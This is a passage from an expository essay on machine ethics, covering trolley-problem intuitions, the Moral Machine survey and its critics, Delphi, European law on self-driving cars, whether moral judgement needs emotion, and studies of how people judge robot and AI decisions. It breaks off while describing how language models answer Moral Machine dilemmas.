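5. If no such feature distinguishes them, the sacrifice is permissible in both groups or in neither.
6. So it is permissible in both groups or in neither.

The third and sixth statements contradict each other. The first two statements come from intuitions about particular cases, while the fourth is a more general judgement about what matters morally.

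The optimistic solution is to reject the fourth statement by finding a difference that explains people's verdicts and showing that it matters morally. The second step is needed because, if people turned out to be responding to hair colour, we would conclude that their verdicts were wrong, not that hair colour matters. The pessimistic solution is to stop trusting intuitions about the cases, which removes our reason to accept the third statement.

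Königs favours the pessimistic solution because decades of work have produced no generally accepted principle, and because the difference between people's verdicts on the push and the trapdoor is hard to justify. Greene trusts the verdict on Switch and rejects the one on Footbridge, but Königs thinks we should distrust both.

The trapdoor result is weaker evidence than it seems. Each participant in Greene's experiment judged only one version, and approval was about 30 percentage points higher for the trapdoor than for the push. That gap could arise if only three in ten people would judge the two cases differently and the rest would judge them the same. The result shows that something odd affects many verdicts, but not that everyone's case intuitions are confused. It also doesn't show whether the mistake is to condemn the push or to accept the trapdoor.

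### From trolleys to cars

Königs thinks crash cases differ too much from trolley cases for a verdict on one to settle the other. Crash cases involve uncertainty, for example, and other road users who react to what the car does. But he thinks the two are similar enough for the distrust to carry over. These views are consistent. If a thermometer gives contradictory readings in a bath, you shouldn't rely on it in a swimming pool, even though the pool may be at a different temperature.

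He therefore advises machine ethicists to start from more general judgements. One is that it is worse to kill many people than few. Another is that people in cars should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen less dangerous ways to travel. It also seems worse to kill someone at a pavement café than someone who has chosen to take part in traffic.

One objection is that the trolley stories are misleading because they are so simple, and that people would judge realistic crash cases better. Königs replies that nobody has shown that simplicity causes the problem, and that researchers tend to simplify crash cases too. He adds that realistic cases involve risk, which people are notoriously bad at judging. This last point is persuasive about unaided reactions, but less so about the considered judgement of someone who has studied accidents for years and has often corrected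 their predictions against what happened.

Another objection is that general judgements may just be summaries of many case intuitions, in which case anyone who relies on them is still relying on those intuitions. Königs replies that trolley and crash cases would be a tiny part of what they summarise. If a principle summarised 1,000 case judgements and 20 were about such cases, 98% of its support would remain even if all 20 were worthless. He also points out that our general judgements conflict with our trolley verdicts, so they can't simply be a summary of those verdicts.

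That answers the objection that the principles would be worthless, but it doesn't show that they apply when one person must die to save others. The other 980 judgements might be about theft, lies and broken promises, and a principle that fits all of them could still need an exception for such sacrifices.

### Kamm and the case for using cases

In Rawls's version of reflective equilibrium, judgements about particular cases start with some credibility, just as general principles do. Singer thinks the unreliability of deontological intuitions shows that this method is fundamentally misguided. Folke Tersman replies that the method can take this unreliability into account. Greene similarly recommends "double-wide reflective equilibrium", in which we also consider scientific knowledge about our own judgements. Königs wants machine ethicists to ignore, or at least heavily discount, intuitions about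 particular crashes.

Kamm gives a privileged role to intuitions about cases. She compares cases that differ in one respect, looks for a principle that explains her verdicts, and asks whether that principle expresses a plausible value or a plausible view of how people should treat one another. She would therefore reject a principle about hair colour too. She and Königs agree on what a solution would need, but he doubts that anyone will find one.

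Kamm has a good reply to anyone who would ignore cases altogether. She used the turntable case as a counterexample to Thomson's principle about redirecting danger, but it works only if we trust her verdict on it. Similarly, the principle that it is better to kill fewer people seems obvious until we think of the surgeon in Transplant. Königs could reject the operation by appealing to a general right over one's own body, but many people's confidence that this right outweighs five lives comes from their confidence about cases like the surgeon's.

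Giving the intuitions less weight is easier to defend than ignoring them. People reject Transplant almost unanimously, and they can give a reason they still accept on reflection. Their different verdicts on the push and the trapdoor lack that support, so those verdicts deserve less weight.

### What a designer may conclude

Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail as two people are crossing in front of it against a red light. The car can go straight and kill them, or swerve and kill one person sitting outside a café. Its designer feels strongly that it should not swerve.

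If she accepts Greene's argument, she should give that feeling little weight, since nothing has prepared people for machines that choose between victims. She should compare the results of each policy, including its effect on people's trust in cars. She would probably decide that the car should swerve, unless the wider effects outweighed the extra life saved.

If she accepts Berker's objection, she can't dismiss the feeling because of where it comes from. She first has to find out what it responds to. If giving the café a red awning would change how she feels, she should ignore the feeling. If she would feel differently about a victim who was driving another car, she may be responding to the customer having nothing to do with the traffic, and she has to decide whether that matters.

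On Königs's view, she should set the feeling aside and apply general principles, but here they conflict. Swerving would kill fewer people, but the customer has not chosen to take part in traffic and the pedestrians have broken a rule, which are both reasons to go straight on. To program the car, she has to decide how much each consideration counts. Suppose she combines the last two by counting the customer as *u* people, so that the car swerves only if more than *u* people are in its way. Her principles imply that *u* is greater than 1, but she can't tell from them whether it is 1.5, in which case the car should swerve to save the two pedestrians, or 5, in which case it should not.

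To choose a value, she will probably have to consider cases, such as whether the car should swerve to save two people, or four, or ten. Königs's advice is still useful as a reason for caution. She can consider many cases instead of one, change details that should make no difference, and discard any verdict that changes with them.

Kamm's method would also have her compare many cases, but she would trust the verdicts more and use them to look for a principle that explains *u*. If the only principle that fit the verdicts drew a distinction she couldn't defend, such as whether the car hits someone with its front or its side, she would have no good reason to program that principle into the car.

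## Copying the public's answers into machines

The designer of the car with failed brakes had no principle for deciding how many pedestrians' lives should outweigh the life of one café customer. She could instead ask the public and program the car to follow the most popular answer. Researchers have tried to build such systems for car crashes and everyday moral questions.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt began with the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. Each picture in its main survey shows a self-driving car that will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they think the car should choose. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

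Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session. Twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The website also randomly varied three other things: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers separate the effects of features that appeared together in a dilemma. If the young pedestrians had usually been crossing legally, for example, a preference for people who obey the law would have looked like a preference for the young.

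The researchers measured each preference as the difference between two probabilities. For age, they subtracted the probability that visitors spared the old from the probability that they spared the young, averaging over everything else in the pictures, and got 0.49. If one of the two groups always survives, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the figures for all nine preferences.

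| Preference for sparing | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| High over low social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

These figures don't show how many people hold each preference. The figure for age would be the same whether every visitor spared the young three times in four or three quarters of visitors always spared them and the rest never did.

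The researchers also grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, where people also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly. A manufacturer that followed local opinion might therefore have to make its cars behave differently when they cross a border.

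Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status people more strongly, and visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. A car that copied these preferences would discriminate most against poor people in the countries that are already most unequal.

The sample is another weakness, because visitors chose to take part and did not necessarily represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of public opinion, but suggest that the visitors resembled the people most likely to buy the first self-driving cars. That resemblance could help a manufacturer predict sales, but it is less helpful for deciding what the cars should be allowed to do to pedestrians, many of whom will never own one.

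### Learning a model of each voter

Counting votes is no use in a dilemma that nobody has voted on. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, therefore used data from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a system that could choose an outcome in new cases. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) outlines this approach, which has four steps:

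1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. A program uses each person's answers to learn a model of that person's preferences.
3. The program summarises all these models in a single one.
4. When a new dilemma arises, a voting rule uses the summary to pick an outcome.

Suppose a car must hit either three jaywalkers or one pedestrian who is crossing legally. Each voter's model gives a group one point per person, plus a bonus if the group is crossing legally, and spares the group with more points. The simplest way to summarize the voters' models is to average their bonuses.

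| Voter | Bonus for crossing legally | Points for the three jaywalkers | Points for the legal pedestrian | Whom to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 2 | Jaywalkers |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 | Jaywalkers |
| Third | 7 | 3 | 8 | Legal pedestrian |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 | Legal pedestrian |

Two of the three voters would spare the jaywalkers, but a car that used the average would spare the legal pedestrian, because the third voter cares so much about the law. Whether strong preferences should count for more is itself a moral question. Noothigattu and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of which voting rules are efficient, but someone still has to decide what counts as a vote.

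A model also learns nothing about features that the survey left out. In the Moral Machine, everyone in the car's path was certain to die, so the answers don't show how much people would care about the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of death, which a car on a real road would have to take into account.

### Delphi and everyday situations

Other researchers tried to cover all of everyday life. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that gave a short verdict on any situation a user typed in. They had trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Small changes in a description could change the verdict. For example, Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

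People who checked Delphi's answers judged 92.1% of them correct, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger language model without this special training. However, members of the public soon found that Delphi approved of genocide if it made everybody happy. The test contains mostly everyday situations, so a high average score is weak evidence of how a model will judge extreme ones.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), criticised the whole project. One of their concerns was that a system that calls actions right or wrong makes moral claims, even if its developers only want to describe what people think. Jiang's team replied that Delphi was an experiment and that nobody should rely on it for moral advice. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), they say Delphi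 predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. They acknowledge its biases and limited cultural awareness, and favour a hybrid that combines learned judgements with explicit principles.

The reply is a reasonable description of the research, but a user who typed in a question saw an answer such as "it's okay", which sounds like a moral verdict rather than a prediction about Americans. Researchers have since asked general-purpose language models moral questions, including Moral Machine dilemmas.

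### Answers that people disown

People sometimes give survey answers that they would not want anyone to act on. The Moral Machine's pictures gave visitors no way to say that a victim's age or sex should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. Some participants had to choose which group a car should save, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

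Awad and colleagues replied that the new option was attractive partly because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had addressed this problem in a second study, where the new option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table shows how the wording affected two of the answers, using figures from Paulo and colleagues.

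| Question format | Save the young | Treat young and old equally | Save more people | Treat larger and smaller groups equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants had to choose a group | 96.1% | Not offered | 99.6% | Not offered |
| Equal treatment offered | 22.2% | 77.3% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Equal treatment offered, mentioning killing | 38.8% | 61.1% | 81.6% | 17.9% |

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, visitors could adjust a slider for each of the nine preferences, with the middle position indicating a preference for equality. The 585,531 people who moved at least one slider still showed a strong preference for saving the young. But on social status their most common choice was equality, although they had tended to save high-status characters in the pictures.

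Both methods have drawbacks. Each slider's starting position was based on the visitor's earlier answers, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have left it near that position to avoid contradicting themselves. They also point out that "treat equally" could mean either ignoring a feature or choosing at random. A car that chose at random between saving one person and saving five would kill the five half the time, and hardly anyone in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted to save fewer people.

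In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it could save. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. A designer can therefore be fairly confident that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore social status. But people's answers about age depend so much on the question that she can't simply look up what the public wants.

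### Whether a majority can give permission

People could all give the same answer, however researchers asked the question, and still be wrong. The philosopher John Harris compares the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that we shouldn't ignore majorities just because they can be wrong, especially since research has not shown that moral philosophers have more reliable intuitions than other people. This is a good defence of asking the public, but it doesn't justify doing whatever they say. Paulo and colleagues recognise this. If 70% of a population were elderly and most people voted for cars to spare the elderly, the result might only show which group was larger.

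Awad and colleagues give a more practical reason for consulting people. If the public objects to how self-driving cars behave, people won't use them, and everyone will lose the benefit of safer roads. Governments therefore have a reason to find out what people think and to explain any decision that goes against it. But the researchers also say that public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy.

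It is also unclear which preferences the cars would have to follow to be acceptable. According to Nyholm, the same team also found that people want other people's cars to minimise total harm but want their own to protect whoever is inside. Customers would therefore be disappointed by a car that minimised harm, even though the same car would please them when they were pedestrians.

### How crashes differ from trolley cases

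In 2016, Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that programming a car for accidents is much less like a trolley case than many people had assumed. The table lists the main differences they discussed and one more, repetition.

| | Trolley case | Programming a car |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Someone must decide immediately | People decide long before any crash |
| Decision-makers | One person | Engineers, companies, regulators and others |
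| Outcomes | Certain | More or less probable |
| Responsibility | Philosophers usually set it aside | Courts, victims and the public will ask who is to blame |
| Repetition | One event | Every car with the same software follows the same policy |

Differences in risk alone can change what a car should do. Suppose a car can brake in a straight line, with a 10% chance of killing each of two pedestrians, or swerve, with a 30% chance of killing one cyclist. The car should swerve if its designer compares the numbers of people in danger, but it should brake if she compares expected deaths, because braking leads to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 deaths on average and swerving leads to 0.3.

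Responsibility can matter too. Everyone on the tracks in the standard trolley cases is equally innocent, but in traffic one person may have caused the danger by driving recklessly. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that such a person should sometimes bear more of the risk.

Repetition may make it easier to justify saving the larger group. By Rawls's test, someone who doesn't yet know where she will be has reason to accept this policy, because she is more likely to be in the larger group. But the argument doesn't work for someone who often sits at pavement cafés and rarely crosses the road, because the policy would increase her risk.

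Some critics think such choices will hardly ever arise. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash will also be going too fast to make a meaningful choice between victims. Rebecca Davnall argues that if a car is working normally and something is within its braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. The early crashes that Nyholm describes also had more ordinary causes. In 2016, for example, a Tesla's sensors failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky, and a Google car hit a bus. Afterwards, Tesla promised better sensors, and Google promised software that would better predict what buses do.

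Geoff Keeling replies that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps physicists although no real gas obeys it exactly. Imagined crashes can similarly help people work out what matters to them, such as whether the number of lives at stake should count at all. The comparison is helpful, but physicists know when a real gas will depart from the ideal law and by how much. Nobody has a similar way to adjust a verdict about certain death to fit a 10% risk of death.

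Kamm is less favourable to the comparison. In 1996 she imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to decide in advance whether to program it to hurry to hospital even if it would hit pedestrians. Car designers face a similar choice, but she now emphasises how real crashes differ from trolley cases, for example because the people in a real crash may not be equally innocent. She adds that many of the imagined car crashes don't raise the questions that trolley cases were meant to answer. Königs advises distrusting intuitions about crashes more generally, which is another reason not to copy trolley verdicts into cars.

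### Planning that distributes risk

Awad and colleagues noted that cars have to divide risk between people even when no crash is inevitable. When a car overtakes a cyclist, for example, leaving more room makes the cyclist safer but may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. A car makes choices like this throughout every journey.

In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues designed software that generates many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk each path creates for everyone nearby. It calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm. It then compares the paths using five principles: reduce the total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of responsibility, and keep each risk below an acceptable maximum. The team tested the software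 in 2,000 simulated traffic situations, but it still needs testing on real roads.

A simplified example shows how two of these principles can conflict. The numbers are the risks to each person, in arbitrary units.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| In between | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
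| Close to the oncoming car | 9 | 1 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

The first path has the lowest total risk, but the second is much better for whoever is worst off. Suppose the car minimises

total risk + *k* × highest individual risk.

The first path has a penalty of 12 + 10*k* and the second has a penalty of 13 + 5*k*, so the car gives the cyclist more room if *k* is greater than 0.2. The designer must still choose *k*. Public opinion could help, but she would need to ask people how to share small risks, and the Moral Machine did not include that question.

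The car could also slow down and stay behind the cyclist, which would be safer than any of the three paths. But a car that only minimised risk would never drive at all, so the software needs a maximum acceptable risk, and the designer has to weigh safety against people's interest in getting somewhere.

### What the law requires

The German ethics commission's 2017 rules prohibit cars from choosing victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Under the rules, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. The commission's members disagreed about whether a car could ever sacrifice one person to save several. They also thought that nobody could standardise genuine dilemmas in advance or program an ethically unquestionable solution to them.

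Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of this into law. A self-driving car must have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If harm to one person or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. But the act has no rule on whether the car should save the larger group, even though saving more people is one of the preferences the public seems to agree on most.

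Another German rule from 2022 requires that a car not give the people outside it less protection than the people inside. A Mercedes representative had previously said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. The European Union adopted similar rules for fully automated vehicles in the same year, including a ban on weighing personal characteristics, and said that cars should take account of how vulnerable different road users are.

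Applying both of these European requirements together could be difficult. A cyclist is more vulnerable than someone in a car, and the software can allow for this without using personal information. But an old person is more likely than a young one to die in the same collision. If the software included age in its estimates of harm, it would predict injuries more accurately, but it would also treat people differently because of a personal characteristic.

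Other countries have concentrated on general safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, as of 2023, no federal or state law specified how a car should choose between victims. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to reduce the risk of a crash if its automated system fails, but does not specify whom the car should protect if a crash is unavoidable. Where no law governs that choice, the manufacturer makes it, either deliberately or as a side effect of how its software estimates and compares risks.

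## Whether moral reasoning needs emotion, regret or accountability

A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian feels nothing about it, even if it was following a rule its manufacturer chose carefully. Some philosophers would say that such a machine cannot make moral judgements, because moral judgement depends on emotion and machines have none.

The claim that moral reasoning needs emotion comes from sentimentalism, the view of David Hume and others that moral judgements resemble judgements of beauty. May explains in *Moral Rationalism on the Brain* that you can believe Tehran is the capital of Iran without feeling anything, but it is hard to imagine truly believing that Yosemite is breathtakingly beautiful if you have never felt awe. Sentimentalists likewise think that nobody can truly judge an injustice to be wrong without feelings such as compassion or indignation. Rationalists, including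 May, think that moral judgement depends on reasoning, which may be quick and unconscious, and that emotions only assist it.

Sentimentalists can accept that a machine might give the right moral answers. They compare it to someone blind from birth, who can judge that ripe bananas are yellow by relying on what other people see. On their view, the machine's moral judgements would be derivative because they would rest on other people's feelings. This reasonably describes a program trained on human verdicts, such as Delphi. But the blind person still knows that bananas are yellow, so the comparison doesn't show that a machine's moral answers would be unreliable.

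### Psychopathy

Sentimentalists often cite psychopaths, who feel little remorse. May repeats the case of a burglar who found an elderly man at home, beat him unconscious because he wouldn't "shut up", then napped on the sofa until the police woke him. Some prisoners with psychopathy have difficulty telling moral rules from conventions. Sentimentalists argue that if psychopaths reason as well as anyone else, their lack of feeling must explain why they misunderstand morality.

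May replies that people with psychopathy don't reason as well as other people. They tend to have poor attention, delusions of grandeur and difficulty learning from punishment. Railton adds that they are bad at foreseeing harm to themselves. The burglar's nap, for example, was foolish as well as callous. Their amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex never develop properly, and both regions contribute to learning in general.

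This reply undermines the sentimentalist argument, but it doesn't show that poor reasoning is the cause. Psychopaths have both emotional deficits and poor reasoning, so comparing them with other people can't show which one matters. To find out, we would need to study people who have only one of the two.

### Brain damage in adulthood

Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seem to lose many of the gut feelings that guide decisions, but keep much of their intelligence. One patient, Elliot, had surgery for a tumour the size of an orange. Afterwards he could no longer manage his time, and he lost his job. Another, Tammy Myers, often spends all day on the sofa because even deciding what to do next is agonising.

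Such patients usually give normal answers about how someone should act in an imaginary situation. May concludes that they still know right from wrong but struggle to decide what to do themselves, even when choosing apples at a shop. The lesion studies described earlier complicate this conclusion, because similar patients approve of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge unusually often. Losing these feelings apparently changes some moral judgements without removing the ability to make them.

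A sentimentalist could reply that the patients had normal feelings as children and still remember what they learned. That would also explain why they differ from psychopaths, whose brains developed abnormally from early in life.

### Learning, judging and being moved

The claim that morality depends on emotion could mean that people need emotion to learn what is wrong, to judge that something is wrong, or to be motivated by that judgement.

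There is fairly good evidence that emotion plays a role in moral learning. A child who is not troubled by other people's distress, or by punishment, misses much of what teaches other children how to behave. But a machine could get similar information from numerical rewards or human writing.

The evidence about judging is weaker, because the adult patients can still judge. Emotion might also follow a judgement instead of causing it. May describes brain-wave recordings which suggest that people judge an act immoral a few milliseconds before they judge it disgusting. Moral judgement also depends on abilities that are useful far beyond morality. Suppose Grace puts what she thinks is poison in a friend's coffee, but it is actually sugar. To condemn her, you have to work out what she believed. Participants judged such failed attempts less harshly when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt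 the temporoparietal junction, which people use to work out what others believe.

Elliot's difficulties suggest that people need feelings to turn their judgements into decisions. May thinks an android without goals or desires would probably be incapable of full moral judgement. But a goal doesn't have to involve a feeling. A chess program chooses its moves to win, and presumably feels nothing when it loses. A machine could similarly have the goal of not harming people.

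Another problem is that findings about human brains may not apply to machines. May argues that feelings contribute to nearly all human thought. People with Capgras syndrome, for example, see their relatives' faces without the usual feeling of familiarity and conclude that impostors have replaced them. Yet software can recognise a face without any such feeling. Similarly, even if people need feelings to make moral judgements, some machines might not.

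### Agreements without feelings

Railton thinks machines could take part in a moral community without feeling anything. If a machine could predict the results of its actions, assess benefits and harms to itself and others, make commitments and control its behaviour, it could negotiate terms of cooperation with people and keep to them. It could also model what people want without reliving their experiences.

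His example is a corporation, which has no unified consciousness or emotions but can still make contracts and carry out its obligations. The weakness of this example is that corporations consist of people. If a company keeps a promise because its directors would be ashamed to break it, its conduct depends partly on their feelings. Still, the other party needs the company to keep the promise, and an enforceable contract can secure that even when the directors feel no shame.

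A contract doesn't protect people from someone who is good at evading it. Railton notes that people with Machiavellian personalities can succeed for a long time by exploiting others' trust. He thinks they would be much worse at building a community that shares knowledge, and that building one is closer to what artificial intelligence is for. But a single machine could still do well by exploiting a community that people had already built.

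### What remains after a justified choice

A machine that made excellent moral decisions might still lack the moral residue, such as regret, that a dilemma leaves people with. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that conflicting duties are more like conflicting desires than conflicting beliefs. If you think a shop is open and find it closed, you stop believing it is open. But if two friends marry on the same day and you go to one wedding, you still wish you could have gone to the other. Williams thought a duty you rightly set aside can persist in the same way.

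A painful feeling about a choice can be fitting without showing that the choice was a strict dilemma. Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that guilt could be appropriate whichever option someone chose. Some philosophers infer that both options were wrong, because they assume that guilt is appropriate only for wrongdoing. Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own makes that assumption doubtful. We expect the driver to feel worse about it than any bystander does, although he has done nothing wrong.

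Marcus also thought these feelings were useful because they give people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer such conflicts arise. Regret can prompt people to apologise and repair the damage, and it can reassure others. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people were less distrustful of someone who approved of a sacrifice if that person said the decision had been very difficult.

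Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* imagines a trolley driver who climbs out of the wreckage, announces that he did the right thing and gets on with his life. We would think he was some kind of monster. The article suggests that self-driving cars differ from him because they can keep learning from their mistakes. That learning may protect other pedestrians, but it doesn't help the person who was hit or their family.

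A machine could do some of this repair without feeling regret. Suppose a hospital program schedules operations by urgency, scored from 0 to 10. A man with a score of 5 expects a knee operation on Monday, but an emergency patient with a score of 9 takes his place. On Tuesday, someone with a score of 6 arrives. If the program only compares urgency, it postpones the man's operation again, and could keep doing so for weeks. If it records the broken commitment and adds 2 points to his score, he has a 7 and goes first. Another emergency with a score of 9 would still take priority.

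The program could also explain the delay to him and tell the hospital's managers how often it breaks commitments, so that they can decide whether to open another operating theatre. This would serve the purpose Marcus had in mind.

Other parts of regret are harder to replace. If the man died while waiting, his family might want to know that somebody was sorry, and an apology written by a program that felt nothing would mislead them. They might also deserve compensation, but the program has no money of its own. People at the hospital would have to apologise and pay.

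### How people judge machines that face dilemmas

Someone who is accountable for a decision has to explain it and accept blame if it was wrong. Moral reasoning can be good without accountability, since an anonymous letter can contain excellent moral advice. But accountability matters when we decide whether to let a machine act, so psychologists have studied whether people hold machines to the same standards as humans.

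In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues gave 316 people a story about four miners on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. The miners will die unless someone diverts the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. A repairman makes the decision in one version, and a repair robot makes it in the other. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train. They blamed the man more for diverting it than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for either choice.

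*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 experiments that led researchers to a similar conclusion, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. Other results fit this pattern less well.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked students to judge a railway worker or an artificial intelligence program on scales of up to 100 points. In Switch, 195 students blamed the program more than the worker, whether or not it diverted the trolley, with average ratings of 44 and 32. They also rated the program's behaviour as less moral, at 53 compared with 62. In Footbridge, another 194 students did not judge the worker and the program significantly differently. They rated pushing as less moral than doing nothing, at 38 compared with 64.

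In a third experiment, 236 students judged both dilemmas. They again rated the program's behaviour in Switch as less permissible than the worker's, but the overall differences in blame and morality between the two disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Footbridge provokes a strong emotion that distracts people from who is acting, although they didn't measure emotion. Since their results varied between experiments, the safest conclusion is that people's aversion to the push extends to machines.

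In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) reused the mine train dilemma in a study of 1,002 adults in the United States. They added two versions that mentioned the engineers who had programmed the robot. The table shows how many participants thought it permissible to divert the train, or to program the robot to do so, and how many thought the agent should do it.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
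|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with a mention of the engineers who programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Responses to the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. Mentioning the engineers reduced approval by 8 to 13 percentage points compared with the robot alone. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards because they have time to think. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how much time anyone had. The differences between the engineers and the repairman were only borderline significant. Most participants still approved of diverting the train in every version.

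Surprisingly, another 89 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it. Some may have misunderstood the questions. Others may have thought, as a believer in strict dilemmas might, that the agent would do wrong either way and should choose the lesser wrong.

People also don't always want machines to save the greater number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments in which participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. Everyone in the mine train story is equally innocent, so the story can't reveal this preference.

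### Trust in artificial advisers

People may also expect machines to be utilitarian without wanting them to be. Myers and Everett tested this in four studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, 1,008 participants read advice about sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to smother the crying baby or redirect poisonous gas from a room of several patients to a room with one. The advice and the reason for it were the same whether the adviser was human or artificial, but participants trusted the artificial advisers less and blamed people more for following their advice.

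Participants also tended to distrust both human and artificial advisers who recommended sacrificing someone as a means. This was partly because many disagreed with the advice, but some distrust remained after the researchers controlled for disagreement. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser were less confident that they would agree with it again than they would have been with a human.

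In the last study, 377 people compared recommendations from four advisers on whether an employee called James should kill a colleague to stop a bomb that would kill five others. One adviser always recommended killing and another never did. A third changed its answer from no to yes when the bomb threatened 1,000 people. The fourth made the same change when the employee was called Julie instead of James. Participants most trusted the adviser that never recommended killing, and least trusted the one influenced by the employee's sex. Of the participants, 48.5% thought the adviser that always recommended killing was the most likely to be artificial.

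This helps to reconcile the findings, because "I expect a robot to sacrifice the one" can mean either that it ought to or that it probably will. People can predict the sacrifice and still distrust a machine that makes it. Trust is also a poor measure of good advice. Participants had more trust in the adviser that never recommended killing than in the one that took account of 1,000 lives, although such a large number matters under many moral theories.

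### When a verdict carries over to a machine

These experiments can't show whether a verdict that is right for a person is also right for a machine. If the same reasons apply to both, the same verdict should apply, even if people feel differently about the two cases.

Humans and robots sometimes have different obligations. Someone who could stop a trolley only by jumping in front of it is allowed to refuse, because morality doesn't usually require people to give up their lives for strangers. A robot heavy enough to stop the trolley should jump, assuming that it has no interests of its own. In her later argument about Switch, Thomson says that a bystander may not kill the workman to save the five if he would refuse to give up his own life for them. This objection doesn't apply to a robot that would readily destroy itself to save the five. But the robot's willingness doesn't show that it may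 kill the workman, who loses just as much whether a human or a robot throws the switch.

Relationships can also give a person moral reasons that a machine lacks. In another of Myers and Everett's dilemmas, Janet has planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but her mother is lonely and stuck at home after an operation. Janet has a special reason to stay because the woman is her mother. A robot choosing between the same two jobs would have no such reason, unless it or its owner had made a commitment to the mother. But if Janet asks a machine for advice, it should take her relationship with her mother into account, because the decision is Janet's.

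## How language models answer moral dilemmas

Someone in Janet's position can already ask a chatbot whether to stay with her mother. To compare such advice with human judgement, researchers have given the same dilemmas to language models and to people.

### Moral Machine cases

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) generated 50,000 self-driving car dilemmas, described them in words and asked models from 2023 which of two outcomes was better. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 chose an outcome in about 95% of cases or more, and Llama 2 did in about 80%. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never chose, so Takemoto left it out. He then calculated the models' preferences in the same way as the original survey.

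Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but many of their preferences were stronger. GPT-4, for example, favoured humans, larger groups and people crossing legally more strongly than the survey's respondents did.

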